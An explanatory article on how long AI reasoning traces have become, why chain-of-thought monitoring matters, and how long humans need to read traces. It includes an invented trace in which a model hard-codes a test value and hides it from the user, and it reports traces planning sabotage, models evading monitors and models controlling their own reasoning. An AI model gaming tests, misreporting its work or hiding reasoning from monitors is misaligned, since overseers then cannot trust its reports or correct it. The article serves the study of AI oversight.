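# The length of AI reasoning traces and the time humans need to read them

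## What a reasoning trace is and why anyone would read it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and averages roughly three quarters of a word in ordinary English prose. The model produces one token at a time. It processes all the text so far, picks a next token, adds it to the end, and repeats.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text before its final answer, which is the part meant for the user. In the intermediate text, the model typically restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a result and drops lines of work that fail. This text is the reasoning trace, which most research papers call the chain of thought. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems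 on a hard American school mathematics exam with one attempt at each, against 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. These scores help explain why other developers followed. Developers now usually offer a reasoning effort setting, which makes a model write more or less before it answers.

An invented example shows the parts. A programmer asks a model to repair a function that computes the average of a list of numbers, because one of the function's tests fails. The trace might run:

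> The test fails when the list is empty, because the code divides by zero. What should the average of an empty list be? I have no instructions for that. Wait, the test expects 7 there, which looks like a typo. I should probably tell the user. But the task is to make the tests pass. I will just return 7 for an empty list and move on.

The final answer might then be, "I fixed the crash on empty lists, and all tests now pass." The trace has 67 words and about 80 tokens, since most short words and all punctuation marks take a token each. The answer has 12 words and is true, but a programmer who read only the answer would not learn that the function now returns a nonsense value. They could also find the 7 by reading the new code carefully, but the trace includes the reason for it and the point where the model skipped telling the user.

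### The case for monitoring traces

A monitor is a person or, more often, another model that reads reasoning traces to detect misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), written by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, makes the case for monitoring. The argument starts from how developers train reasoning models. They reward the model for a good final answer and usually don't grade the trace, so the trace can contain things that training has pushed out of the answers, including an intent to misbehave. Older chat models could also show step-by-step working when a user asked for it, but that working was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of their output.

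Their main argument is that on hard enough tasks a model has to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which each pass sends information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can also move sideways, from earlier tokens to later ones, but not back down. To build further on a result from the top of the stack, the model must write it out as a token and read it in again at the bottom. The trace therefore works as a scratchpad, and a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through it at some point.

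In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give this argument a numerical measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through a readable step such as a written token. They measure length in simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and count operations that can run in parallel as one. For a transformer with L layers, internal vectors of width D and a text of T tokens, the depth grows at most in proportion to L(log T + log D). For Gemma 3 27B, Google's open-weight model, they calculated an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations, or 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts.

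Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to that bound. A longer prompt therefore allows almost no extra step-by-step work that the model doesn't write down, whereas each token it writes starts a new pass that can build on the last one. If a model feeds its internal state back to itself in place of written tokens, the bound over T_cot such steps becomes proportional to L × T_cot × (log T + log D), and a reader can't see any of that work unless somebody finds a way to decode the internal states. These bounds are upper limits on what a model could do unseen, and they don't establish which real tasks fall within those limits.

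People can't necessarily understand what a model has to write down. Korbak and colleagues expect that they usually can, because models first learn from enormous amounts of human text and so tend to use words in a trace roughly as people do. Their "externalized reasoning property" is the combination of two claims, that a transformer must use the trace as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks and that humans can follow the trace by default.

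Models also often write out reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite traces containing phrases like "Let's sabotage", and one in which an agent explained that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. OpenAI found in March 2025 that a second language model could effectively flag such reasoning by reading the traces of a leading reasoning model during training. Traces have also helped developers notice faults in their own tests, for example that a model had memorized the answers or realized it was being tested. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of this success came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from habit. The difference matters because a model can lose the habit without becoming less capable.

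Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from a trace what the model did or is about to do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested it in 24 environments. In almost every one, monitors that read traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

### Where the case is weak

The 2025 paper recommends monitoring traces in addition to using other safety methods, because monitoring has limits. A trace is an incomplete record, and even on a hard task the written part may look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the model's internal activity. Some serious harms may need little reasoning at all, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. When a task doesn't force the model to write out its reasoning, a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety. A model that is aware of being watched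 might also learn to write less or to disguise what it writes.

They also warned that ordinary development decisions could spoil the traces. Much more training on final answers alone might let the wording drift from readable English. Grading the trace directly, even just to make it shorter, might teach a model to leave out parts of its reasoning. Models with new architectures might not reason in text at all.

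Some of this has since come up in practice. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how automated graders had access to the traces in part of the training of recent OpenAI models, and how Anthropic had made the same mistake with several of its own. (The reviewer, at a nonprofit that studies AI control, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.)

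The architecture question came up in September 2026, after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra used "recurrent depth", a technique that runs text through some of the same layers repeatedly before the model writes its next token, so that part of the reasoning never appears in words. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper: "It looks like it can solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head." Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also co-wrote the paper, blamed "confused reporting", and the company's researchers said they had limited how far Astra uses the technique. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, pointed out that reusing layers does not in itself suppress a trace, and that a bigger model also does more computation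 between one token and the next.

Depth gives a way to compare these claims. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) quote Pachocki as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They found that depth in open-weight models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly, though designs that carry a model's full internal state forward from token to token could increase it enormously. But their measure deliberately ignores ordinary training, which can change what a model writes without changing its architecture.

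Astra's test results suggest that this gap is real. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions to alter their own reasoning. For traces of around a thousand tokens, Astra did so in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings involved no trace, only a series of actions. In the system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. OpenAI had seen no sign of secret messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it judged Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

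Two months later, Pachocki and a group of OpenAI colleagues (2026) concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale. The group studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. It calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and both can improve with the ordinary ways of making models better. Still, the argument that models need to write out their reasoning applies only to tasks they can't do silently, and there are fewer of those as models improve.

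### Who reads, and how much

Korbak and colleagues define a monitor of traces as an automated system that reads the trace and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look into it more closely. Their argument depends on humans being able to understand the text, but software does most of the reading. Human reading is only one of the arrangements in use, so "we can read the model's reasoning" doesn't necessarily mean that a person reads it.

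A person may read the raw trace, word for word as the model wrote it. The limits are time and legibility, meaning how easily a person can follow the wording. A person may instead read a reasoning summary, a shorter text, usually written by another model, that stands in for the trace. This saves time, but the reader depends on what the summarizing model kept. Alternatively, a model may read the raw trace, and a person sees only what that model flags, if anything.

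Two figures describe how well a monitor works. Its recall is the share of bad cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false positives can still be useful when it is easy to have the model try again. If a person has to look into each flag, every false alarm adds reading time.

Whether humans can read the traces depends as much on the amount of text as on the reader. The smallest unit is the trace for a single problem, such as one mathematics question or one bug. An agent trajectory is much larger. It is the full record of a model working on a task with tools, including its reasoning, its actions and the results, which may contain files, web pages and error logs that somebody else wrote. Everything a deployed model writes in a day, across all its users, is larger still. A person might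 study a single trace closely but have no hope of covering a day's output, so somebody has to decide which traces a person will open. In practice, software does much of that sorting.

### Who can see the raw text

Developers can read the raw traces of their own models. For everyone else, access depends on whether the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its trained parameters for others to download and run. Anyone who runs such a model can see every token it generates. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Reasoning Tokens* documentation that models normally return their full reasoning text, with some OpenAI models among the exceptions.

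Customers of the large closed models mostly get summaries of the reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces from the start. It wanted to keep them useful for monitoring by not training them for politeness or policy compliance, and it did not want to show users unpolished traces. It also cited competitive advantage. In 2025, Anthropic chose to show the full, raw reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7, arguing that this would help users understand and check the answers. With the next generation, Claude 4, it switched to summaries written by a different model.

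The current rules are tighter. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, no setting returns the raw trace, and the newest models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary. Each response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software stores and sends back but the customer cannot read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with an optional summary and a count of the reasoning tokens. Google gives Gemini customers summaries and charges them for the full trace. Customers can therefore know how long a trace was and pay for all of it without being able to check any of it.

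A few outsiders get more access. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access resembling an employee's. It also reports that OpenAI ran a pilot that placed METR and Redwood researchers inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

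Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether companies should publish traces. Publishing them would let users spot and report problems, but it would also give companies a strong motive to train the traces to look respectable, which could make them useless as evidence. So for the most widely used closed models, mainly the developer's staff and a few invited evaluators can read the raw text. Can they, or anyone, still oversee these systems by reading what the models write, or only by reading what other software has shortened or selected?

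## How long traces have become, and what makes them longer or shorter

How much text a person would have to read depends on how the developer trained the model, the task and the effort setting the user chose. In early 2025, one of the first open reasoning models averaged about 9,000 tokens of reasoning per competition mathematics problem. In September 2026, two leading models with the same overall test score averaged 27,000 and 78,000 tokens per task. The later figures cover different tasks and include text outside the trace, so this comparison alone isn't enough to conclude that traces have grown.

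### How training on checkable answers lengthens traces

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding problems with tests.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full account of how reinforcement learning affects trace length. It describes R1, a reasoning model released that January, and an experimental sibling called R1-Zero. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model that had only learned to continue text, without first showing it worked examples. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.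 The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and using the tags, and did not depend on the length or content of the reasoning.

In each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each attempt with the others at the same question and gave it an "advantage":

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

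GRPO makes the tokens of an attempt more likely in future if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If we count only the reward for correctness and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

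GRPO affects length indirectly. Suppose that in three of the four right attempts the model checked its arithmetic and found a slip, while most of the wrong attempts went straight to an answer. GRPO raises the probability of every token in the right attempts, whether or not it helped. That includes the word "wait" and the check that follows, so the model checks slightly more often next time. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or more than five million attempts. R1-Zero's average response grew steadily, and its accuracy on AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

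Length and accuracy both jumped when DeepSeek raised its limit on each attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, after 8,200 training steps. An attempt that hits the limit is cut off before it reaches an answer, so it earns no reward even if the reasoning was sound. The limit therefore indirectly penalizes long traces. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, describes the same effect in other projects. One project with a limit of 24,000 tokens settled at an average of about 9,000, and another with a limit of 16,000 settled at about 5,000, though the projects differed in other ways too, so the limits may not explain the whole gap. A third raised its limit from 8,000 to 16,000 and then to 24,000, and performance improved each time.

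DeepSeek also noticed a sudden rise in the use of "wait" during training and called it an "aha moment". But when Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model used to train R1-Zero, it already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" without any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its self-correcting answers weren't necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a habit the model had picked up from human text.

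Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen traces. *Rank-R1* (2025) describes models trained to rank search results, whose rewards rose while response length stayed about the same. The paper suggests that the task was simple and that the starting model had already learned to follow instructions and reason reasonably well. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes small models trained to answer questions about images, whose responses shrank sharply early in training even as accuracy improved. When the researchers rewarded length directly, responses became much longer but accuracy barely changed. Training lengthens traces usefully when longer attempts are more often correct, most clearly in hard mathematics and coding.

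### The length bias in GRPO

Some of the growth may come from a quirk in the training algorithm GRPO. The standard version divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so every token carries a weight of A / length. Liu and colleagues pointed out that this favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones, because it spreads the penalty over more tokens. If two wrong attempts each have a penalty of 1, the penalty per token is 0.001 for an attempt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.0001 for one of 10,000, so the algorithm discourages each token of the longer attempt a tenth as strongly.

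For right answers, the bias favours short ones, because a reward of 1 reinforces each token of a 1,000-token answer ten times as strongly as each token of a 10,000-token answer. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the model is right. On hard questions, where most attempts fail, the bias towards long wrong answers can outweigh the bias towards short right ones.

Liu and colleagues removed the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") and compared it with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Responses grew along with rewards under both methods. After the improvement in rewards slowed, responses kept growing under ordinary GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO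 also made wrong answers to test questions substantially shorter, and accuracy held up. The bias can therefore explain some of the padding but not all of the growth.

Liu and colleagues found the same fault in all five open-source implementations they examined of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but the code did. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the habit over from the first stage of training, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so dividing by that length does no harm.

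A second group found the bias independently. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), right and wrong attempts roughly balance within a single GRPO step, so the effect on training is small. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that scores whole responses instead of separate tokens.

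It is hard to say how much of R1-Zero's growth in trace length came from this. The main formula in *DeepSeek-R1* works on whole attempts and has no division by length, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's software divided by length.

### When a longer trace helps

Researchers can also change the length of a trace after training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review, describes how a group at Stanford and the University of Washington did this with s1, a model whose reasoning training took about seven hours on a single graphics processor. To cut a trace short, the group inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by "Final Answer:". To extend it, they blocked that marker and added the word "Wait", and the model continued reasoning. Accuracy rose as the traces became longer.

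Longer traces improve accuracy only up to a point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested s1 and a similarly sized version of R1 on 60 AIME problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The R1 version got 28.2% right at 500 tokens and 37.8% at 2,000, a gain of about three percentage points for every 500 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens, so a longer trace would have given a person more to read without a better answer.

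Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, roughly estimated in 2025 that reasoning training and longer traces contributed about equally to the improvement in reasoning models. It based the estimate on two Claude models, treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, then comparing 3.7 with and without "extended thinking", the setting that gives it a long trace. Anthropic never confirmed that the two models were related in this way, and Epoch called its estimates highly uncertain.

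The philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. His evidence includes the two charts from OpenAI's launch of o1. They show accuracy on AIME rising from around 20% to around 80% with 100 times more computing at the time of answering, but only from around 33% to around 66% with 100 times more computing for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts the general point but not the precision of these figures, because the charts have few data points and no numbers on their computing axes. Epoch agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to fit more of those steps into the computation behind a single token, so the model has to write them down.

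### What makes traces shorter

The most direct way to shorten traces is a length penalty in training. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a right answer and takes off 0.1 for every 10,000 tokens. A right answer of 5,000 tokens then earns 0.95, and one of 40,000 earns 0.6. Even when every attempt at a question is right, the shorter ones score above average, so the model keeps learning to be brief on problems it has already mastered. If the penalty is too steep, the model can learn to skip checks it needs.

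*RPO* (2026) describes a way to speed up reinforcement learning by training on part of the reasoning. Small models trained this way beat those trained with ordinary GRPO when the reward took length into account, but could lose performance when it didn't. Commercial developers have trained for brevity too. Epoch notes that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning substantially less wordy than Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Korbak and colleagues warned that this kind of pressure may also remove parts of the reasoning that a monitor needs.

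Users can shorten traces by lowering the reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran Claude Opus 5 on GDPval-AA, a set of professional work tasks. The model used about eight times as many output tokens at the highest effort setting as at the lowest. A figure for a model's trace length is therefore hard to interpret without the effort setting.

Price gives users a reason to choose the lower settings. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. At the September average of 78,000 tokens per task, the output costs $3.90, about half of the total cost of a task. Most of the rest goes on text the model reads. At the listed speed of 62 tokens per second, writing 78,000 tokens also takes about 21 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for tools. Developers compete on both price and speed.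 OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises that the model needed about 40 minutes per task in a simulated test of computer use, against about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher.

A model can also write less if it does more computation before each token, and the simplest way to achieve this is to make the model larger. Epoch reports that models' ability to solve problems in a single pass, without writing anything down, appears to be improving exponentially. It doesn't credit reinforcement learning for this, and suggests that the improvement may require larger models. As this ability improves, problems that once took a long trace could need far fewer tokens.

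Recurrent depth, the technique in the reports about Astra, gets more computation out of the same layers. In a model with 60 layers, the text normally passes through each layer once before the model produces a token. If the middle 20 layers run four times, the text passes through the equivalent of 120 layers, although the model has no more parameters. The model may then be able to do a chain of steps before producing the next token that used to require writing several tokens. Engineers often call such a model a looped transformer. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released one called Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. It is open-weight, so outsiders can study how looping affects its traces.

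But looping doesn't guarantee short traces. Astra's low token counts could just as well come from a larger model, training for brevity, or better choices about what to try first, and the published counts aren't enough to determine the cause.

### Published lengths from 2024 to 2026

Public figures on trace length are patchy and rarely measure the same thing. OpenAI hid o1's traces, so the earliest firm figures come from open models. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on competition mathematics problems, using under 7,000 on easy ones and over 18,000 on the hardest. *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025) measured an average of 14,698 output tokens for R1 on physics problems, compared with 4,035 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company.

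In May 2025, DeepSeek released an updated R1 called R1-0528. In the update's documentation, DeepSeek reports that the average number of tokens used per AIME question rose from 12,000 to 23,000, while accuracy on the 2025 exam rose from 70% to 87.5%. DeepSeek attributes the gain to deeper reasoning, but other parts of the training also changed, so the extra tokens may not explain all of it.

However, a comparison by Epoch found that a newer model needed less text to reach the same accuracy. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 reached the same level with about 5 million. Because o4-mini ran at high effort and GPT-5.2 at low effort, the comparison only shows a drop in the text needed for a given result. Both figures are totals for the benchmark,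 not typical trace lengths.

Artificial Analysis provides token totals for a broader set of tests, its Intelligence Index, which covers coding, science, general knowledge and agent tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 used about 58 million output tokens for the whole set, twice as many as Opus 4.5 but less than half of GPT-5.2's 130 million.

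The clearest comparison of recent models is Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Both models scored 53 on the September version of the Index at maximum effort, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. That would be about 20,000 and 58,000 words of ordinary prose, though code and mathematics often take more tokens per word.

| Date | Model | Published figure | What it counts | Source |
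|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1 | AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the computing | Computing per question; no token numbers | Epoch AI |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2–3 times as many tokens; extended thinking multiplies this by another 10–20 | Average output tokens in Epoch's own tests | Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 8,793 | Reasoning tokens per competition mathematics problem | *DeepSeek-R1* |
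| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 14,698 | Output tokens per physics problem | *Symbolic or Numerical?* |
| January to May 2025 | R1 to R1-0528 | 12,000 to 23,000 | Average tokens per AIME question | DeepSeek |
| April to December 2025 | o4-mini (high) to GPT-5.2 (low) | 43 million to 5 million | Total output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6; GPT-5.2 | 58 million; 130 million | Total output tokens for an early 2026 version of the Index | The Decoder |
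| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 110 million | Total output tokens for a later version of the Index | Artificial Analysis |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra; Claude Fable 5.1 | 27,000; 78,000 | Average output tokens per Index task, both at maximum effort | Artificial Analysis |

These figures do not cover the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The trace lengths of Astra and Fable 5.1 differ by a factor of almost three at the same score, so a newer model's ability is a poor guide to its trace length.

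DeepSeek reports limits on the length of a single trace, but not how long its longest traces were. R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens in the last part of its training, and R1-0528 had a limit of 64,000 tokens in tests. A trace that reached either limit would be as long as nearly 50,000 words of ordinary prose. An agent can write even more, because it may reason again each time a tool returns a result.

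### What the averages and totals hide

An average doesn't show how long the longest traces are, and those are the most likely to be too long for a human to read. For example, nine hypothetical tasks of 5,000 tokens and one of 735,000 would also average 78,000. Tasks on the Index do vary enormously, from single factual questions to simulated projects of several weeks with thousands of source files. A reader who planned for the average would set aside far too much time for the factual questions and far too little for the projects.

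The mix of tasks in the Index also changes. According to Artificial Analysis, the September update replaced one set of agent tasks with a broader one and a command-line test with a harder version. Fable 5.1 had scored 66 on an earlier version of the Index, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported at the model's release on September 1. Eight days later it scored 53. A rise in tokens per task between two versions could likewise come entirely from changes in the tests.

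Output tokens also include more than the reasoning trace. Artificial Analysis divides them into reasoning and answer tokens. A request for a long report can produce many output tokens with little reasoning, and in agent work the model also writes commands, code and messages to tools. The figures of 27,000 and 78,000 therefore overestimate trace length, by an amount that may differ between the two models. About 4% of the output tokens in Fable 5.1's release test came from older Claude models, because Anthropic's system passes requests that trip a safety filter to those models.

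The same figures are too low for an agent trajectory because they leave out everything the model read. A person checking whether an agent understood an error message has to read the message too. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so equal token counts may represent somewhat different amounts of text.

### Fewer tokens for the same result, more for bigger tasks

There is evidence both that traces shrink as models become more efficient and that models produce more text as they take on bigger jobs. Both can be true because a model can use less text for a given task and still write more in total when its tasks grow.

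There is good evidence that token counts have fallen for a fixed task and a fixed level of accuracy. On FrontierMath, they fell more than eightfold in eight months. Cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, as one would expect if the newer model did more work per token. Part of the saving came from choosing the right effort setting, since running GPT-5.2 at high effort would have produced more text and probably more correct answers.

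When developers have aimed for the highest possible score, traces have become longer in some cases and shorter in others. R1-0528 wrote almost twice as much as R1 on the same exam, and Opus 4.6 used twice as many tokens as Opus 4.5. But on a set of coding tasks, Astra at maximum effort used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 7 points higher. Developers can use a better model's efficiency to shorten traces or to attempt the same problem more thoroughly, and companies have made different choices.

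A given model writes more on harder tasks. R1 wrote more than twice as much on the hardest mathematics problems as on the easy ones. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern across several datasets, in both ordinary chat models and reasoning models. The paper also cautions that longer traces don't guarantee better answers, because a model may carry an early mistake through the rest of the trace.

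It is less clear whether agent runs are becoming longer over time. On GDPval-AA, where a turn is one round of writing and receiving results, Fable 5.1 averaged 60 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 45. OpenAI's newer model, Astra, averaged 24 on the same tasks, though it scored slightly lower than Sol. Runs will become longer overall only if people give models larger tasks, and averages from standard tests will show this only if the tests also use larger tasks.

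Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more tokens on the same task from using more tokens because the task is bigger. It argues that, over a certain range, an AI's computing costs grow with the size of a task much as a human worker's costs do, and that beyond that range each further improvement takes more and more computing. If output grows in step with those costs, a job ten times as large produces roughly ten times as much text, and even the eightfold saving on FrontierMath would not stop the total from growing.

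## How long a person needs to read a trace

At an ordinary reading speed, a person needs about 85 minutes to read 27,000 tokens of plain English and about 4.1 hours to read 78,000. Those were the average outputs per task of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and they include some text outside the trace. The times come from a simple formula:

minutes = tokens × words per token × number of passes ÷ words read per minute

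For Fable 5.1, the reading time is 78,000 × 0.75 × 1 ÷ 238, or about 246 minutes. The token count is the most certain of the four numbers because software can count tokens exactly. The other three depend on the text, the reader and what the reader is looking for.

### Words per token

The figure of 0.75 words per token is a rule of thumb for English, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives another, about four characters per token. Text with unusual words has fewer words per token. In *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits "Mangione" into two tokens and "flugelhorn" into four, but keeps "trumpet" as one.

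The rule fails for mathematics and code, where much of the text consists of symbols. Suppose a trace contains the line `if total/len(xs) >= 2*limit:`. Counting by spaces, the line has four words. A tokenizer would typically split it into about a dozen tokens, or 0.33 words per token. Using 0.33 in the formula would cut the estimated reading time by more than half. But a reader looking for a bug has to check every symbol in those four "words", so the lower ratio needs a much lower reading speed. Using the prose values for both probably gives too short a time.

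### How fast people read

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading silently in English averaged 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so the 78,000 tokens would take most of them between 3.3 and 5.6 hours.

Many textbooks give 300 words a minute as normal. Brysbaert traced that number to short tests with easy texts and, in one influential case, to ten readers who seem to have been MIT undergraduates. Even 238 may be too high for the general public, since most participants were university students. One study found 248 words a minute for students and 218 for other adults.

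Harder text is slower. In one experiment, people read easy passages at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. Word length explains much of the difference, and Brysbaert suggests an adjustment for English:

expected words per minute = 238 × 4.6 ÷ average number of letters per word

The difficult passages averaged 5.4 letters per word, so the adjustment predicts 203 words a minute, somewhat more than people managed.

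We can also check the main formula by counting characters, which avoids the estimate of 0.75 words per token. At four characters per token, 78,000 tokens are 312,000 characters. Someone reading 238 words a minute covers about 1,330 characters a minute, counting 4.6 letters and a space for each word. This gives 3.9 hours, close to the earlier 4.1, so the choice of unit hardly matters for ordinary prose.

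The purpose of the reading matters far more. Brysbaert's average covers reading for comprehension or fun and leaves out proofreading and studying for facts, but checking a trace for a mistake is closer to studying. Recent measurements of study speed in his review range from 39 to 171 words a minute. In one experiment, participants studied at 54 words a minute but read matched texts at 189. In another, from 1931, students read psychology texts at 212 words a minute when told to go as fast as possible, 122 when told to read carefully, and 104 when they also took notes. Both careful groups remembered more than the fast one, but taking notes brought no further benefit.

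A speed of 100 words a minute is therefore a reasonable working figure for reading prose carefully. The studies behind Brysbaert's average used normal text, and proofs or program code may well take longer.

Reading time also depends on the reader and the setting. Reasonably proficient Dutch speakers read an English novel 17% more slowly than one in their own language, which would add about 50 minutes to the 4.1 hours. In one study, students observed in a laboratory read a textbook chapter in 34 minutes, while those at home reported taking 69 minutes and did no better on the quiz. The longest laboratory study in the review had people read for 80 minutes at a time. Brysbaert also had 48 volunteers time themselves reading whole books. They averaged 260 words a minute, but they chose the books, and most picked detective, mystery or fantasy novels. Readers would probably not keep up that pace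 through four hours of a model's reasoning.

### How many passes

Reading the whole text once counts as one pass. Reading it once and then rereading half counts as 1.5 passes, and two reviewers each reading it once count as two.

Readers have reasons to reread parts of a trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) examined how people look for errors in reasoning traces. Participants had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off.

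According to Brysbaert, people study more slowly mainly because they jump back and reread, so measured study speeds already include rereading. Two passes at 238 words a minute amount to 119 words a minute overall, not far from the 1931 rates for careful reading. A calculation at 100 words a minute should normally use a single pass to avoid counting the rereading twice, unless a second person also reads the trace.

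### Why speed reading doesn't solve the problem

Eye movements limit how fast anyone can read. The eyes stop about four times a second, take in roughly seven letters clearly at each stop, and then jump ahead. Brysbaert quotes the reading researcher Mark Seidenberg's calculation that this amounts to 1,680 letters a minute, or about 280 words if each word and its space take up six characters.

Speed-reading courses have promised faster reading since at least 1959. In a review of the research, *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, Rayner, Schotter, Masson and colleagues (2016) found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. They put good college-educated readers at 200 to 400 words a minute, and mention a speed-reading champion who got through a new Harry Potter novel in about 47 minutes, or more than 4,200 words a minute. Brysbaert cites the review for the conclusion that nobody can read more than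 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

Some apps try to speed up reading by flashing words one after another in the same place, so that the eyes don't have to move. This works for short bursts. In one experiment with paragraphs of around 100 words, six of nine people reached 1,652 words a minute and could still answer at least three of four questions. But when people read a chapter of a novel this way for more than 20 minutes, with a button to pause the text, they averaged only 200 words a minute and understood less than people who read it from a book. According to Rayner and colleagues, practice and better language skills, such as a larger vocabulary, do help people read faster. A reviewer who reads traces every day might become somewhat faster, but nothing in this research suggests a tenfold gain.

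### Reading times for four lengths

The table uses 0.75 words per token and one pass.

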